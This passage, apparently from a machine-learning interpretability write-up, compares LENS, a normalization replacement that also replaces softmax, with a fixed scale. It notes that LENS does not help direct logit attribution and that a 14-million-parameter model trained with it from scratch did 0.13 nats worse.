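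LENS changes much more than a fixed scale does, since it also replaces softmax. Its multiplier still depends on the token, so it can't be folded into the weights and doesn't help with direct logit attribution. A 14-million-parameter model trained with LENS from the start did 0.13 nats worse than the standard one, so here too the replacement benefited from weights that had first been trained with normalization.
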